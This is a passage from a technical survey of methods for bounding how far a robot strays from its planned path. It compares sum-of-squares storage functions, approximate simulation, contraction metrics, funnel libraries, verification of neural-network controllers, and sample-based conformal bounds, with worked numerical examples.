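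They attribute the gap mainly to the controller. The best controller in the game switches abruptly between extreme commands, which a low-degree polynomial can only approximate. The search also minimises the size of the whole set, including speed and turn rate, though collisions depend only on the car's position and heading. They gave the game a similar objective to keep the comparison fair, and leave a search that minimises only the relevant errors to future work.

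For a four-state car, the game is the better choice. It took 5 minutes and gave a bound of 0.1 m, whereas the polynomial search took 2 minutes and gave 0.3 m. The planned point moved at no more than 0.1 m/s, so it would take at least three seconds to travel 0.3 m.

The polynomial method is most useful on models that are too large for a grid. Singh and colleagues apply it to an eight-state model of a small plane, whose equations do not split into smaller groups. The planner uses a four-state model in which the plane flies at a constant 6.5 m/s, turns with a radius of at least 30 m and climbs or descends at up to 0.65 m/s. The computation took under two hours and gave a bound that extends 5.6 m ahead of and behind the planned position, 3.8 m to each side and 4.5 m above and below it.

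These are wide margins for a plane that fits in a box 2 m long and 2 m wide. To fly straight through a gap between two buildings, the plane would need 3.8 m for its error and 1 m for its wing on each side, or 9.6 m in total. In simulation, the plane stayed inside its tube as it flew among trees and buildings, and the planner found the route in about 0.1 seconds. The simulation doesn't test whether the eight-state model matches a real plane.

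The bound depends on the planning model as much as on the number of states. The planned speed equals the airplane's normal speed in level flight, so the airplane can use only part of its speed range to catch up while climbing or descending. In another example, a six-state quadrotor moving in a vertical plane follows a point whose acceleration is at most 0.5 m/s². The search took 172 seconds and gave a bound of 0.36 m horizontally and 0.03 m vertically. The planned motion is gentle and close to what the quadrotor can do.

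### Choosing the planner's limits with the bound

Giving a planner more freedom increases the tracking error, so the plan must stay farther from the machine's constraints. Engineers often settle this trade-off by trial and error. Yin and colleagues instead compute a storage function that works for a range of planner limits, then search for the widest limits for which the plan and its error bound still fit within the machine's constraints.

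In the example, a double pendulum with four states follows a plan made for a single pendulum with two. The first link must stay within 0.6 radians of upright and turn at no more than 1.3 radians per second. When the planner may use 99% of both ranges, the simulated pendulum breaks a limit. At 98%, the error bound still crosses the limits, so safety is unproven. The search gives slightly tighter ranges, 95.4% for angle and 94.0% for speed, which make the plan provably safe.

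As in the maze example, the planner checks its limits only at its own time steps. Yin and colleagues assume that the plan also stays within them between steps.

### Translating the planner's commands

A related method comes from software verification, where engineers prove facts about a large program by checking a smaller one that can imitate it. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2008) applies the idea to machines described by linear equations, and requires the machine to imitate the planning model only to within a known distance. *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation* (Pappas and Girard, 2009) develops this into a method for designing controllers.

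The method needs a simulation function and an interface. The simulation function W(x, z) is never smaller than the distance between the machine's position and the planned position. The interface is a tracking controller that receives the planner's command v as well as both states. Together, they must make W fall whenever W is larger than γ(‖v‖), where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. It follows that

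position error ≤ max { W at the start, γ(largest ‖v‖) }.

W cannot rise above both terms, because the condition forces it to fall whenever it is above them. A storage function is usually checked for one set of planner limits, but this formula gives a bound for any limit on v. If the planner slows down, the bound tightens without a new search for a storage function.

For a linear tracking model x′ = A₁x + B₁u and a linear planning model z′ = A₂z + B₂v, the interface has the form

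u = Rv + Gz + K(x − Pz).

The matrix P adds the quantities missing from the planned state, so Pz is where the machine should be. The term Gz is the command that keeps a machine at Pz moving with the plan when v is zero, which requires PA₂ = A₁P + B₁G. The term with K corrects errors, and Rv passes on the planner's command in advance. The error e = x − Pz then obeys

e′ = (A₁ + B₁K)e + (B₁R − PB₂)v.

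If the correction alone makes W = √(eᵀMe) shrink at a rate of at least λ, then

γ(‖v‖) = ‖√M(B₁R − PB₂)‖ · ‖v‖ / λ.

The numerator measures how fast the plan can move away from the machine, and λ measures how quickly the machine catches up. For the doorway robot with u = −2e, R is 0, M is 1 and λ is 2. At a planned speed of 0.5 m/s, the formula gives 0.25 m, the robot's lag in still air. If the controller also receives the planned velocity, R is 1 and the formula gives zero.

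### Steady pushes and sudden impacts

The original formula does not account for disturbances. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) adds a term for them and shows why it is needed in a simulation where a robot has to move through a narrow passage. The planner sets the velocity of a point, while the motors control only the rate at which the robot's acceleration changes. The tracking model's six states are position, velocity and acceleration along two axes.

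Without disturbances, the bound is 0.2258 units. Kurtz and colleagues then add a steady push that would move the robot at 0.2 units per second along each axis, and the robot leaves its tube and hits the walls. The correct bound under this push is 0.6767 units, three times as large, and with this margin the robot reaches its goal safely.

When the planned point stands still, the robot stays where the correction balances the push. With the paper's gains, that is about 0.28 units from the planned point, which is outside the original bound and explains the collisions. The corrected formula gives a bound of 0.45 units for the same push, so it is safe but somewhat loose.

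When a legged robot's foot strikes the ground, the force is very large but lasts only an instant, so a limit on the size of the disturbance would be useless. Kurtz and colleagues instead limit how far each impact can move the robot's state. They add the largest jump to the bound and conclude that further impacts do not increase it if they are at least 1/λ seconds apart.

The doorway robot is a counterexample to that conclusion. Suppose the plan stands still, there is no wind, and something knocks the robot 0.1 m in the same direction every half second. Since λ is 2, the knocks are exactly 1/λ apart, and the formula gives a bound of 0.1 m. But the error decays exponentially, so 0.037 m of the first knock remains when the second arrives, and the error reaches 0.137 m. With more knocks it approaches 0.158 m. The proof in the paper assumes the error keeps falling at its initial speed, but the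 decay slows as the error shrinks.

For impacts T seconds apart, the jump term should be multiplied by 1/(1 − exp(−λT)). In the passage example, impacts come every 2.5 seconds and λ is 1.1, so this increases the jump term by only about 7% and raises the stated bound from 0.678 to about 0.71 units. The correction would be much larger for a fast-stepping robot whose errors decay slowly.

### Beyond linear machines

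Linear equations describe few robots well over their whole range of motion. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (Song, Kurtz and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to machines whose equations are linear within each region of states but differ between regions.

Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, give a procedure for more general equations. The designer must first find a controller that makes any motion of the machine converge to any other, and then a function π that assigns a full machine state to each planned state z, so that a machine at π(z) can stay matched to the plan while v is zero. Finding π usually requires solving a partial differential equation, but ordinary algebra is enough if the planning model stays still when v is zero.

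Niu and colleagues' example is an electrical converter with four states and a planning model with one state. The converter turns a 12 V supply into an output between 0 and −120 V. Their formula limits the difference between the planned and actual output to 1,453 V, about twelve times the whole output range, so the guarantee is correct but useless for planning. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight and that the error in simulation is much smaller. The calculation assumes the worst operating point throughout and ignores part of the interface's correction.

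When the initial states match, the bound is proportional to the largest planner command. Reducing the bound to 12 V would require the planner to change the output about 120 times more slowly. The example shows that a method can work for nonlinear equations without giving a usable margin.

### Contraction

If a controller makes all of a machine's motions converge, and the plan is one of those motions, the machine converges to the plan. Contraction theory turns this into a bound. It measures the distance between nearby states with a metric, a matrix M(x) that gives some directions more weight than others. The motions converge at rate λ if

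M′ + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2λM,

where M′ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and J describes how the velocity of the state, with the controller running, changes from one state to its neighbours. The inequality means that the right side minus the left side is never negative in any direction. Without disturbances, the distance to the plan then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt).

A disturbance pushes the machine away while the controller pulls it back. Let D be the largest disturbance, measured as the velocity it adds to the state, and let m₁ and m₂ be the smallest and largest weights in the metric. Then

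‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · [ ‖e(0)‖ exp(−λt) + (D/λ)(1 − exp(−λt)) ].

The effect of the starting error dies away, leaving a tube with a fixed half-width of √(m₂/m₁) · D/λ. For the doorway robot with u = v − 2e, D is 0.1 m/s, λ is 2 and both weights are 1, so the half-width is 0.05 m. Direct calculation gives the same result.

The plan must be one that the machine could follow exactly if there were no disturbances. A robot with mass cannot follow a sharp corner at speed, for example. The planner therefore has to use the tracking model, or a planning model that produces only paths the machine can follow. A contraction tube fits around any such plan, whatever planner produced it. Singh and colleagues credit this use of contraction to *Robust Online Motion Planning via Contraction Theory and Convex Optimization*, a 2017 paper by Singh, Majumdar, Slotine and Pavone. They point out that plans the machine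 can follow exactly take a long time to compute, so they let the planner use a simpler model and accept the mismatch.

The choice of metric can change the bound considerably. Consider a robot with mass, moving along a line, whose position error obeys

e″ = −4e − 5e′ + d,

where d is a push of at most 0.3 m/s². If the robot starts on its plan, the position error never exceeds 0.075 m. The metric that measures squared distance as (17e² + 10ee′ + 2e′²)/9 gives a convergence rate of 1. Following the push through this metric gives a position bound of 0.2 m. The general formula with m₁ and m₂ gives 1.85 m for the same robot and metric, because it covers position and velocity errors in every direction with one number. All three figures are valid bounds, but the largest is about 25 times the true worst case.

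A contraction metric for a nonlinear system may be hard to find by hand. Engineers can search for a polynomial metric with sum-of-squares programming or train a neural network to represent one. If they use a neural network, they must separately prove that the learned metric satisfies the contraction inequality.

### Funnels and the joints between manoeuvres

A funnel is a bound for a single planned motion, so it can be narrower than a bound that covers every permitted plan. At time t, the funnel is the set of states x where S(x, t) ≤ ρ(t), and its width changes with time. The proof requires that S never rise faster than ρ on the funnel's edge, where S = ρ. A machine that starts in the funnel's inlet then stays inside and ends in its outlet.

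Singh and colleagues trace the idea to Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek's 1999 work on robot behaviours. They note that a funnel around a known path is less suitable when the machine discovers obstacles while moving, because each new path would need a new funnel. Majumdar and Tedrake's *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2017) addresses this with a library of funnels computed in advance. The planner joins manoeuvres from the library into a route and checks that their funnels avoid the obstacles.

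A manoeuvre can safely follow another if every state in the first outlet lies in the second inlet:

outlet of manoeuvre i ⊆ inlet of manoeuvre i + 1.

The planner first moves and turns the second funnel to where the manoeuvre begins. If the condition holds at every joint between funnels, a machine that starts in the first inlet stays within the chain to the end.

The shape of the sets matters as well as their size, because lag along the path becomes sideways error when the path turns. Suppose a robot can end a manoeuvre up to 0.3 m ahead of or behind its plan, but at most 0.05 m to the side. Its outlet then does not fit into an inlet of the same shape rotated by 90 degrees. The planner must choose a manoeuvre with a wider inlet, or first let the robot catch up with its plan.

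Whether error accumulates over a chain of manoeuvres depends on how much of it each one removes. Suppose a machine that starts within a distance q of the plan ends within aq + b, where b is the error added on the way. If a is less than 1, error that starts below b/(1 − a) stays below it. If a equals 1, the bound grows by b with each manoeuvre, so no fixed inlet is large enough for a long chain. If a is greater than 1, the bound grows faster still.

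For the doorway robot with u = −2e and manoeuvres that last one second, a is 0.135 and b is 0.26 m. The limit is 0.3 m, the same as the radius of the invariant disc. With inlets of radius 0.4 m, each outlet has a radius of 0.31 m, so the robot can chain any number of manoeuvres. With inlets of radius 0.2 m, the chain fails at the first joint because the outlet, at 0.29 m, is wider than the next inlet. With the weaker motor, which can close the gap at only 0.5 m/s, the guaranteed distance grows by 0.1 m every second, so the robot can chain only a limited number.

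An invariant set requires no checks at the joints between planned segments, because it already covers every sequence of permitted planner commands. A contraction tube doesn't require them either, as long as the machine could follow the whole route. In both cases, if the planned state jumps during replanning, the machine must still be inside the bound afterward.

### Assumptions and tightness compared

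The methods differ in what they require of the plan and in how closely their bounds match the real error.

| Method | Main assumptions | States in the tracking model | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage function found with sums of squares | Polynomial equations; planner inputs within fixed limits | 8, for the plane of Singh and colleagues | About 1.7 or 2.4 times the game's bound for a five-state car; 3 times for a four-state car |
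| Simulation function, linear machine | Linear equations; known limits on planner inputs and disturbances | 6, for the robot of Kurtz and colleagues | Allows 0.45 units for a steady push that holds the robot 0.28 units from a stationary plan |
| Simulation function, nonlinear machine | A controller that makes all motions converge; a matching machine state for each planned state | 4, for the converter of Niu and colleagues | 1,453 V for an output range of 120 V |
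| Contraction tube | A plan that the machine could follow exactly without disturbances | 2, for the robot with mass | 0.2 m with a careful calculation, against a true worst case of 0.075 m |
| Funnel library | Manoeuvres fixed in advance; each outlet fits inside the next inlet | 2, for the doorway robot | Approaches the exact limit of 0.3 m over a long chain |

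## Computer-checked bounds for learned controllers

The proofs in the previous section work with simple control rules, usually linear functions or low-degree polynomials. A learned controller is also a fixed formula, but a much longer one. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights set during training, and applies a piecewise-linear or S-shaped function to the sum. The next layer does the same with the outputs. The resulting formula is not a polynomial, so sum-of-squares programming cannot handle it directly.

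A learned controller also doesn't come with a proof of its error bound. FaSTrack derives its controller from the same value function that gives the bound, and the polynomial search adjusts the controller and the storage function until together they prove one. Training a network to imitate an expert, or to keep the average error low, produces no storage function, so engineers have to look for one afterwards, and one may not exist for the bound they want.

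Engineers can leave such a network unchecked if a proven controller takes over near the edge of the bound, as in FaSTrack. Otherwise, they must check the network itself.

### The gap between samples

Suppose a network steers the doorway robot, and engineers test it at 36 evenly spaced positions on the edge of the 0.3 m disc. At each position, the network moves the robot back towards the plan at 0.7 m/s or more. The plan's motion and the wind together can separate the robot from the plan at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the robot cannot leave the disc at any tested position. Between two tested positions, though, the return speed could drop to 0.5 m/s, and the robot could leave the disc there.

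To rule this out, the engineers need a limit on how quickly the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Every point on the edge is within about 0.026 m of a tested position. If the return speed changes by at most 2 m/s per metre, it cannot fall below about 0.65 m/s, and the test becomes a proof. If it can change by 10 m/s per metre, it might fall to 0.44 m/s, so the engineers need to test about 95 positions instead of 36.

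The number of test points grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition being checked. Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, describe such a check for learned tracking controllers. Their condition depends on the machine's state, the planned state and the planned command. Their quadrotor has nine state variables and three commands, so the condition has 21 variables, and a grid with only ten points per axis would have 10²¹ points. They acknowledge that their Lipschitz constant estimate is too conservative and that the check usually needs a huge number of samples.

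Engineers can also simulate whole flights, but rare failures are easy to miss. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) ran a million simulations of a small network steering a planar quadcopter along a plan past an obstacle. The quadcopter collided in seven of them. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random flights has a 99.3% chance of finding no collision, and even a test of 100,000 has about a 50% chance of finding none.

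Relying on samples during training can also leave a system unsafe. In another test, Nath and colleagues used a learned safety filter, a network that overrides commands it classifies as unsafe. Training typically enforces such a filter's safety conditions only at sampled states. With the filter running, only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

A proof has to cover every state in a region, including those nobody has tested, whereas sampled runs can support a statement that holds with a given probability.

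### Training against a search for counterexamples

Li and colleagues train the controller, the storage function and the bound together, then have a solver search for errors at which the proof fails. The tracking controller is a network that receives the tracking error e and the planner's input v. A final layer can clip its commands to the motors' limits, so the controller never asks for more than they can deliver. A second network, C, defines the storage function

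S(e) = C(e)ᵀC(e) + δeᵀe,

where δ is a small positive number. Whatever the network's weights, this function is positive for every error except possibly zero and grows without limit as the error grows. The bound is an ellipsoid, the set of errors with eᵀEe ≤ 1. Controller, storage function and ellipsoid must satisfy two conditions for every permitted planner input and disturbance:

S(e) ≥ 1 implies S′ < 0

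S(e) ≤ 1 implies eᵀEe ≤ 1.

The first condition makes the set where S ≤ 1 invariant, and the second places this set inside the ellipsoid that the planner uses. Li and colleagues require S to fall everywhere outside the set as well as on its edge, because random samples almost never land exactly on the edge, but many land outside. This requirement also makes an error that starts outside the set move towards it.

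The training loss penalises each sample that violates either condition, and it also penalises the volume of the ellipsoid. Without the volume penalty, training could produce a bound too large to be useful. The network's commands are poor early in training, so the loss also penalises differences from an expert's commands. The expert is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem over the next few moments, using a linear approximation of the equations.

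After training, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a combination of tracking error, planner input and disturbance that violates either condition. It can check the values between samples by bounding the expressions over a whole box of values. It discards boxes that cannot contain a violation and splits the others. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the training data and retrains the networks. If the solver shows that none exists, the program stops, and both conditions hold throughout the search domain, up to the solver's numerical precision.

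The search domain must contain the whole set where S ≤ 1. Otherwise, the error could leave the set through a part of the boundary that the solver never examined. The term δeᵀe makes this checkable by confining the set to a ball of radius 1/√δ. If δ is 0.01, searching all errors up to size 10 is enough.

The program also stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns its latest controller, even if the last search found a counterexample, so a user has to know why the program stopped.

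Li and colleagues test the method in three simulations. In the first, a four-state car follows a point that can move in any direction, and the tracking error stays in the set where S ≤ 1. In the second, a six-state car with tyre forces follows a planned car described only by its position and heading. For this simulation they also train a version without the solver, which violates the conditions substantially more often on fresh random samples.

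The six-state car has a further problem at low speed. The tyre equations divide by the forward speed, and the paper defines the error so that the planned forward speed is zero. Any storage function of the required kind has points on its edge where the speed is zero and the condition is generally undefined. A proof for this car would have to exclude low speeds and show separately that the car never slows down to them.

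The third example is the ten-state quadrotor from FaSTrack, with the same limits on planned speed and wind. The simulated errors stay within the learned bound, and the quadrotor avoids the obstacles. For this model, the solver has to search over ten errors, three planner inputs and three disturbances. Halving each of these 16 ranges once gives 65,536 boxes.

The paper does not state that the final search ended without a counterexample in any of the three examples. Fewer violations do not prove the bound, because the error can escape through a single small patch of the edge where S rises. "Certified" therefore applies only when the solver finds nothing more to correct. For these three controllers, the paper reports only a lower violation rate and simulated runs that stayed within the bound.

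Using the word also requires stating the model and the limits. Li and colleagues limit the commanded tilt to 10 degrees, half of what Chen and colleagues allow. A quadrotor that can tilt further could still use the 10-degree controller, but comparing the sizes of the two bounds would be unfair because a steeper tilt lets the quadrotor correct errors faster. The conditions also assume that the controller adjusts its command continuously, whereas a computer holds each command for a short time.

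A completed proof of this kind would cover every permitted plan for as long as the machine runs, if the model is accurate and the error starts in the set where S ≤ 1.

### Sending a box through the network

Bound propagation starts with a box of possible initial states and computes an overestimate of the states the machine can reach at each later time. If the overestimate touches no obstacle, neither does the machine in the model.

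Consider the doorway robot on a straight line, with a controller that updates its command ten times a second. Its network has two neurons. One outputs e if e is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −e. Multiplied by −2 and 2 and added together, their outputs give u = −2e, the rule from the doorway example. After one update the error is

e + 0.1(u + w),

where w is the combined effect of the plan and the wind, at most 0.6 m/s in either direction. An error that starts within 0.3 m stays within 0.3 m, because 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.3.

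The simplest form of bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. With e between −0.3 and 0.3, u lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the new error is within 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.42 m. This bound is correct but too wide, because the calculation allows e = 0.3 and u = 0.6 at the same time, although the network would command −0.6 at that error. The excess grows with every step, and after one second the computed bound is 3.4 m.

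A method called CROWN keeps more information by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. With suitable parallel lines, it gives

−2e − 0.3 ≤ u ≤ −2e + 0.3,

which preserves the fact that the command opposes the error. The new error is then within 0.33 m, and after one second the range is 0.50 m. Splitting the starting range at e = 0 removes the remaining excess. On each half, both neurons are exactly linear, and the calculation returns the true limit of 0.3 m.

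The excess comes from neurons whose input could fall on either side of the bend in their activation function. A larger network has more of these neurons, so its computed bounds tend to be looser. Nath and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, where the computed sets grow out of control although the simulated motions stay close together.

#### A small controller behind a large planner

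According to Nath and colleagues, bound propagation works only for controllers of up to a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. A diffusion planner, for example, turns random noise into a path over many small steps. They therefore verify only the tracking controller. The planner's finished path is a fixed list of points, and the proof does not depend on how the planner chose them.

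The controller receives the robot's errors relative to the next several planned points. In most of the tests, it has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Nath and colleagues chain 100 copies of the controller and the robot's equations into a single formula. A program then uses this formula to compute a box of possible states for each time step. Bounding the whole chain at once avoids the overestimate that builds up when each step starts from a new box. The plan passes if every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal.

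The largest test uses a 12-state quadcopter in a 5 m cube with a spherical obstacle of radius 1 m. The quadcopter follows a path from a diffusion planner for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The program took 2,153 seconds, or about 36 minutes, to verify these five seconds of flight.

The proof covers starting positions up to 0.1 m from the assumed one along each axis. The other nine quantities, such as velocity and tilt, must start at exactly their assumed values. A real quadcopter cannot meet this condition, so a usable guarantee would need a larger starting box, which would probably make the later boxes larger. The proof also does not cover the motion between time steps.

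Smaller models took less time. Nath and colleagues report 101 seconds for a simple wheeled robot and an average of 123 seconds for a planar quadcopter. These times fell to 52 and 60 seconds when they replaced the equations of motion with a network trained on simulated data, but the proof then applies to the network that imitates the robot.

Each proof covers one plan, as a funnel does, so the method needs a library of verified plans. At run time, the planner proposes a path, and the robot follows the most similar path in the library. If a fraction p of the planner's proposals would be similar enough, the chance that at least one of C random draws will be is at least 1 − exp(−pC). With p = 0.1, 30 draws give a chance of at least 95%. This calculation concerns how closely the robot imitates the planner, and the safety proof for each stored path does not depend on it.

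In the paper's tests, 78.5% of 126 paths from a diffusion planner for the planar quadcopter were safe when the quadcopter flew them without feedback, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For 108 paths from a flow-matching planner, a related type of generative model, the rates were 68.5% and 81.5%. When a vision-language model planned the path from an image and a written instruction, tracking the proposed path directly was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. Within the model and from the chosen starting states, the verified method is safe 100% of the time in all three cases because it discards every path whose boxes touch an obstacle.

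A discarded path may still be safe. The boxes are larger than the true reachable sets, so a box that touches an obstacle shows only that the proof has failed. For the path with seven collisions in a million flights, Nath and colleagues write that the overlap certifies a possible violation. This claims too much, since only the simulated collisions show that a violation can happen.

#### Faster bounds, and networks trained to have them

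A calculation that takes half an hour is of little use while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, present an engine called DiffReach that runs many such calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. It represents a set of states as

c + Az + I,

where z ranges over a fixed box, the matrix A records how the quantities vary together, and I is an interval that covers everything else. The engine uses this form for both the equations of motion and the neural networks, so it does not lose the link between error and command from one step to the next.

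DiffReach can also cover the time between controller updates. It assumes the motor command stays constant until the next update, as it does on a real computer. To enclose the motion during that time, the engine starts with an approximate solution and a guessed interval for its error, then inserts both into the equations of motion. If the resulting error lies inside the guess, the true motion lies inside the enclosure. If not, the engine widens the guess and tries again.

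The engine took only 0.14 seconds to compute 100 steps for one 12-state quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 states in total. For the six quadrotors, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled runs. The description of this test does not mention a learned tracking controller, so the times cannot be compared directly with Nath and colleagues' 36 minutes.

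Splitting the starting box helps here too. In one benchmark, dividing it into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed set from 92 to 28 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Splitting helped less for a simulated arm with ten joints. The computed range of the arm's tip was 0.84 units wide along one axis, compared with 0.48 in sampled runs, and dividing the box into 512 parts reduced it only to 0.74.

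The computed bounds become much looser over long runs. With a learned quadrotor controller, the typical computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled one over the basic time horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude trajectories for which the computed set became infinitely large. Shen and Chou report that this happened for 42% of the trajectories, or 24% when they split the starting ranges of the three rotation angles. The engine is therefore better suited to a planner that replans often than to verifying a long flight in advance.

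Because the engine can calculate how each network weight affects the size of the reachable set, training can penalise large sets directly. Shen and Chou compared networks trained with and without this penalty on 1,000 random starting boxes. The penalised networks had much smaller computed sets, which can make a controller easier to verify, and they tracked or predicted motion only slightly worse.

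Shen and Chou also use the engine inside a planner. The planner computes a reachable set for each candidate plan and penalises sets that are large or touch an obstacle. In simulated pushing and quadrotor tasks, it succeeded about as often as an ordinary planner when disturbances were small, and more often when they were larger. Under the larger disturbances, the ordinary planner with ordinary networks did much worse, especially on the quadrotor.

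These success rates do not test a tracking-error bound. The planner computes the sets of states that the planning model could reach from an uncertain starting state under a given series of planner commands. These sets do not include the tracking controller that follows the plan. The planner also enforces safety only through a penalty, so it could still select an unsafe plan if all the alternatives score worse. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned model of the machine and suggest adding a separate allowance for the model's error.

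### A contraction metric for a whole region

With contraction, engineers don't need a separate proof for each plan, but they have to find a metric in which all motions converge under the learned controller.

Sun and colleagues train a controller network and a metric network together on 130,000 random samples, with a penalty at each sample where the contraction inequality fails. On the nine-state quadrotor, the learned controller takes 0.4 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with 12.6 milliseconds for an earlier method that finds its metric by sum-of-squares programming. The earlier method has to search for a shortest path in the metric before each command, while the learned controller only evaluates its networks. The learned controller's total tracking error in simulation was also about 30% lower.

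The proof was the weak part of the work by Sun and colleagues, who report that SMT solvers could not handle their networks, which have hidden layers of 128 neurons. They offer the grid check and a statistical guarantee as alternatives. They also found that simulated runs converged even when the inequality failed at some states, so good simulations do not show that the learned metric is valid.

Their training ignores disturbances. In *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024) include disturbances in the conditions and train the networks to keep a number α small. A machine that starts on its plan deviates from it by at most α times the largest disturbance. If α is 0.5 m per m/s and the wind reaches 0.1 m/s, the machine stays inside a tube around its plan with a half-width of 0.05 m.

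The designer can choose which quantity this limit applies to, such as the motor command. From a tube around the command, the planner can determine how much of the motors' range to leave free for corrections. The training loss of Sharma and colleagues averages violations over random samples, so a low loss alone does not prove that the tube holds between those samples.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) replaces the samples with bound propagation. The metric is M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network computes the matrix Θ, a is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. The calculation must then show that the contraction inequality holds for every state in a region.

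The order of the algebra turns out to matter. In a one-dimensional example with a = 0, the inequality requires

2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ′ + 2λΘ² ≤ 0,

where J describes how the velocity changes with the state, Θ′ is the rate at which Θ changes, and λ is the convergence rate. Let Θ lie between 0.5 and 1, Θ′ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.5. If the computer bounds each term separately and adds the results, the left side appears to lie between −5.75 and 1.5, which proves nothing. The same expression can be written as

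2Θ(Θ′ + Θ(J + λ)).

Bounding the expression in this order puts it between −5 and 0, and the inequality holds. The second form uses Θ fewer times, so there are fewer places where the calculation can use two different values for it at once.

With ten states, the expression is a matrix of 100 entries, each with its own range. The computer has to show that no matrix within these ranges violates the inequality. Testing every combination of the entries' highest and lowest values would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. A theorem on interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, checks, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

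Harapanahalli and colleagues use the largest violation that these bounds allow as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the inequality holds throughout the region, so no separate verification is needed. They begin with a region 1% of the intended size and enlarge it each time the loss reaches zero.

The test system is a simulated quadrotor with ten states: position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The verified region extends 10 m from its centre along each axis and includes velocities up to 5 m/s along each axis and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

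The tracking controller is

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′,

where π is the learned network, x′ is the planned state and u′ is the planned command. When the machine is exactly on its plan, the first two terms cancel and the machine applies the planned command. The controller works for any plan that the model can follow exactly, provided that a tube around the plan fits inside the verified region.

This last condition is much stricter than the size of the region suggests, because the proof does not show that the machine stays in the region. The paper's sufficient test takes the radius of the largest ball around the plan that fits inside the region and divides it by √(b/a), where a and b are the lower and upper limits on the metric's weights. Here a is 1 and b is 50, so the radius shrinks by a factor of about 7. For a quadrotor hovering level at the centre, the nearest edge of the region is the tilt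 limit of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians. The test then guarantees convergence only from errors of up to about 0.055, which is 5.5 cm if only the position is wrong.

The true safe range may be much larger. Harapanahalli and colleagues simulated 100 runs from random states in the region. Some left the region, but the controller brought them back and they converged to the plan. The proof does not cover those runs, and the paper lists a guarantee of staying in the region as future work.

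It also leaves limits on the motor commands to future work. In the model, the controller directly sets the rates at which thrust and angles change, and these rates have no limits. A real quadrotor needs time to start rotating and has a maximum rotation speed, so it may be unable to carry out the commands the proof relies on.

The model has no disturbances either. The contraction formula from the previous section can add them, but the verified convergence rate is only 0.1 per second, so the bound tolerates only small ones. For a quadrotor that starts on a level hovering plan, the same simple test guarantees that the tube stays inside the region only for disturbances up to about 0.0055 m/s, far less than the 0.1 m/s of wind in FaSTrack's quadrotor example. A faster verified rate or a metric with more even weights would allow stronger wind.

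## Bounds estimated from sampled runs

Every proof so far requires equations for the machine, and a proof about a learned controller also requires a network small enough to analyse. Engineers who lack either can run the machine many times, measure how far it deviates from its plan, and infer a bound for later runs. This bound holds only with a stated probability, called its coverage. The calculation uses only the measured errors, so it works for a network of any size, but the bound applies only if later runs resemble the measured ones.

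### From 199 runs to a 95% bound

The simplest method is split conformal prediction. After training the controller, an engineer makes 199 more runs, called calibration runs, with random starting states, plans and winds, and records the largest tracking error in each. The bound is the 190th smallest of these errors.

If the machine makes one more run under the same random conditions, there are 200 worst errors, and the newest is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It lies within the bound if its rank is 190 or lower, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%. Ties can only raise this figure. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

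For n calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the kth smallest worst error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the method gives no finite bound. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999. The word "split" refers to keeping the calibration runs apart from the training data. A controller tuned on the calibration runs would do better on them than on new ones, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely.

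The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 199 runs the engineer might have drawn. A set with unusually small errors gives a bound that is too small. If the errors vary continuously, about 46% of calibration sets give a bound whose true coverage is below 95%, though usually by only a percentage point or two. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage can use the 195th smallest error instead. It falls below the true 95th percentile only if at most four of the 199 runs exceed that percentile, which has a probability of 2.7%.

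### Tubes whose width depends on the plan

A single width must cover the largest tracking error on any plan, so it is wider than necessary on slow, straight segments. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou, 2020) instead trains a network to predict the width at the next step of a plan from the current width, the planned state, the planner's input and the time.

Training uses the check loss, which penalises a tube more for being too narrow than for being too wide. If y is the measured error and r is the predicted width, then

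loss = α(y − r) if y > r

loss = (1 − α)(r − y) if y ≤ r.

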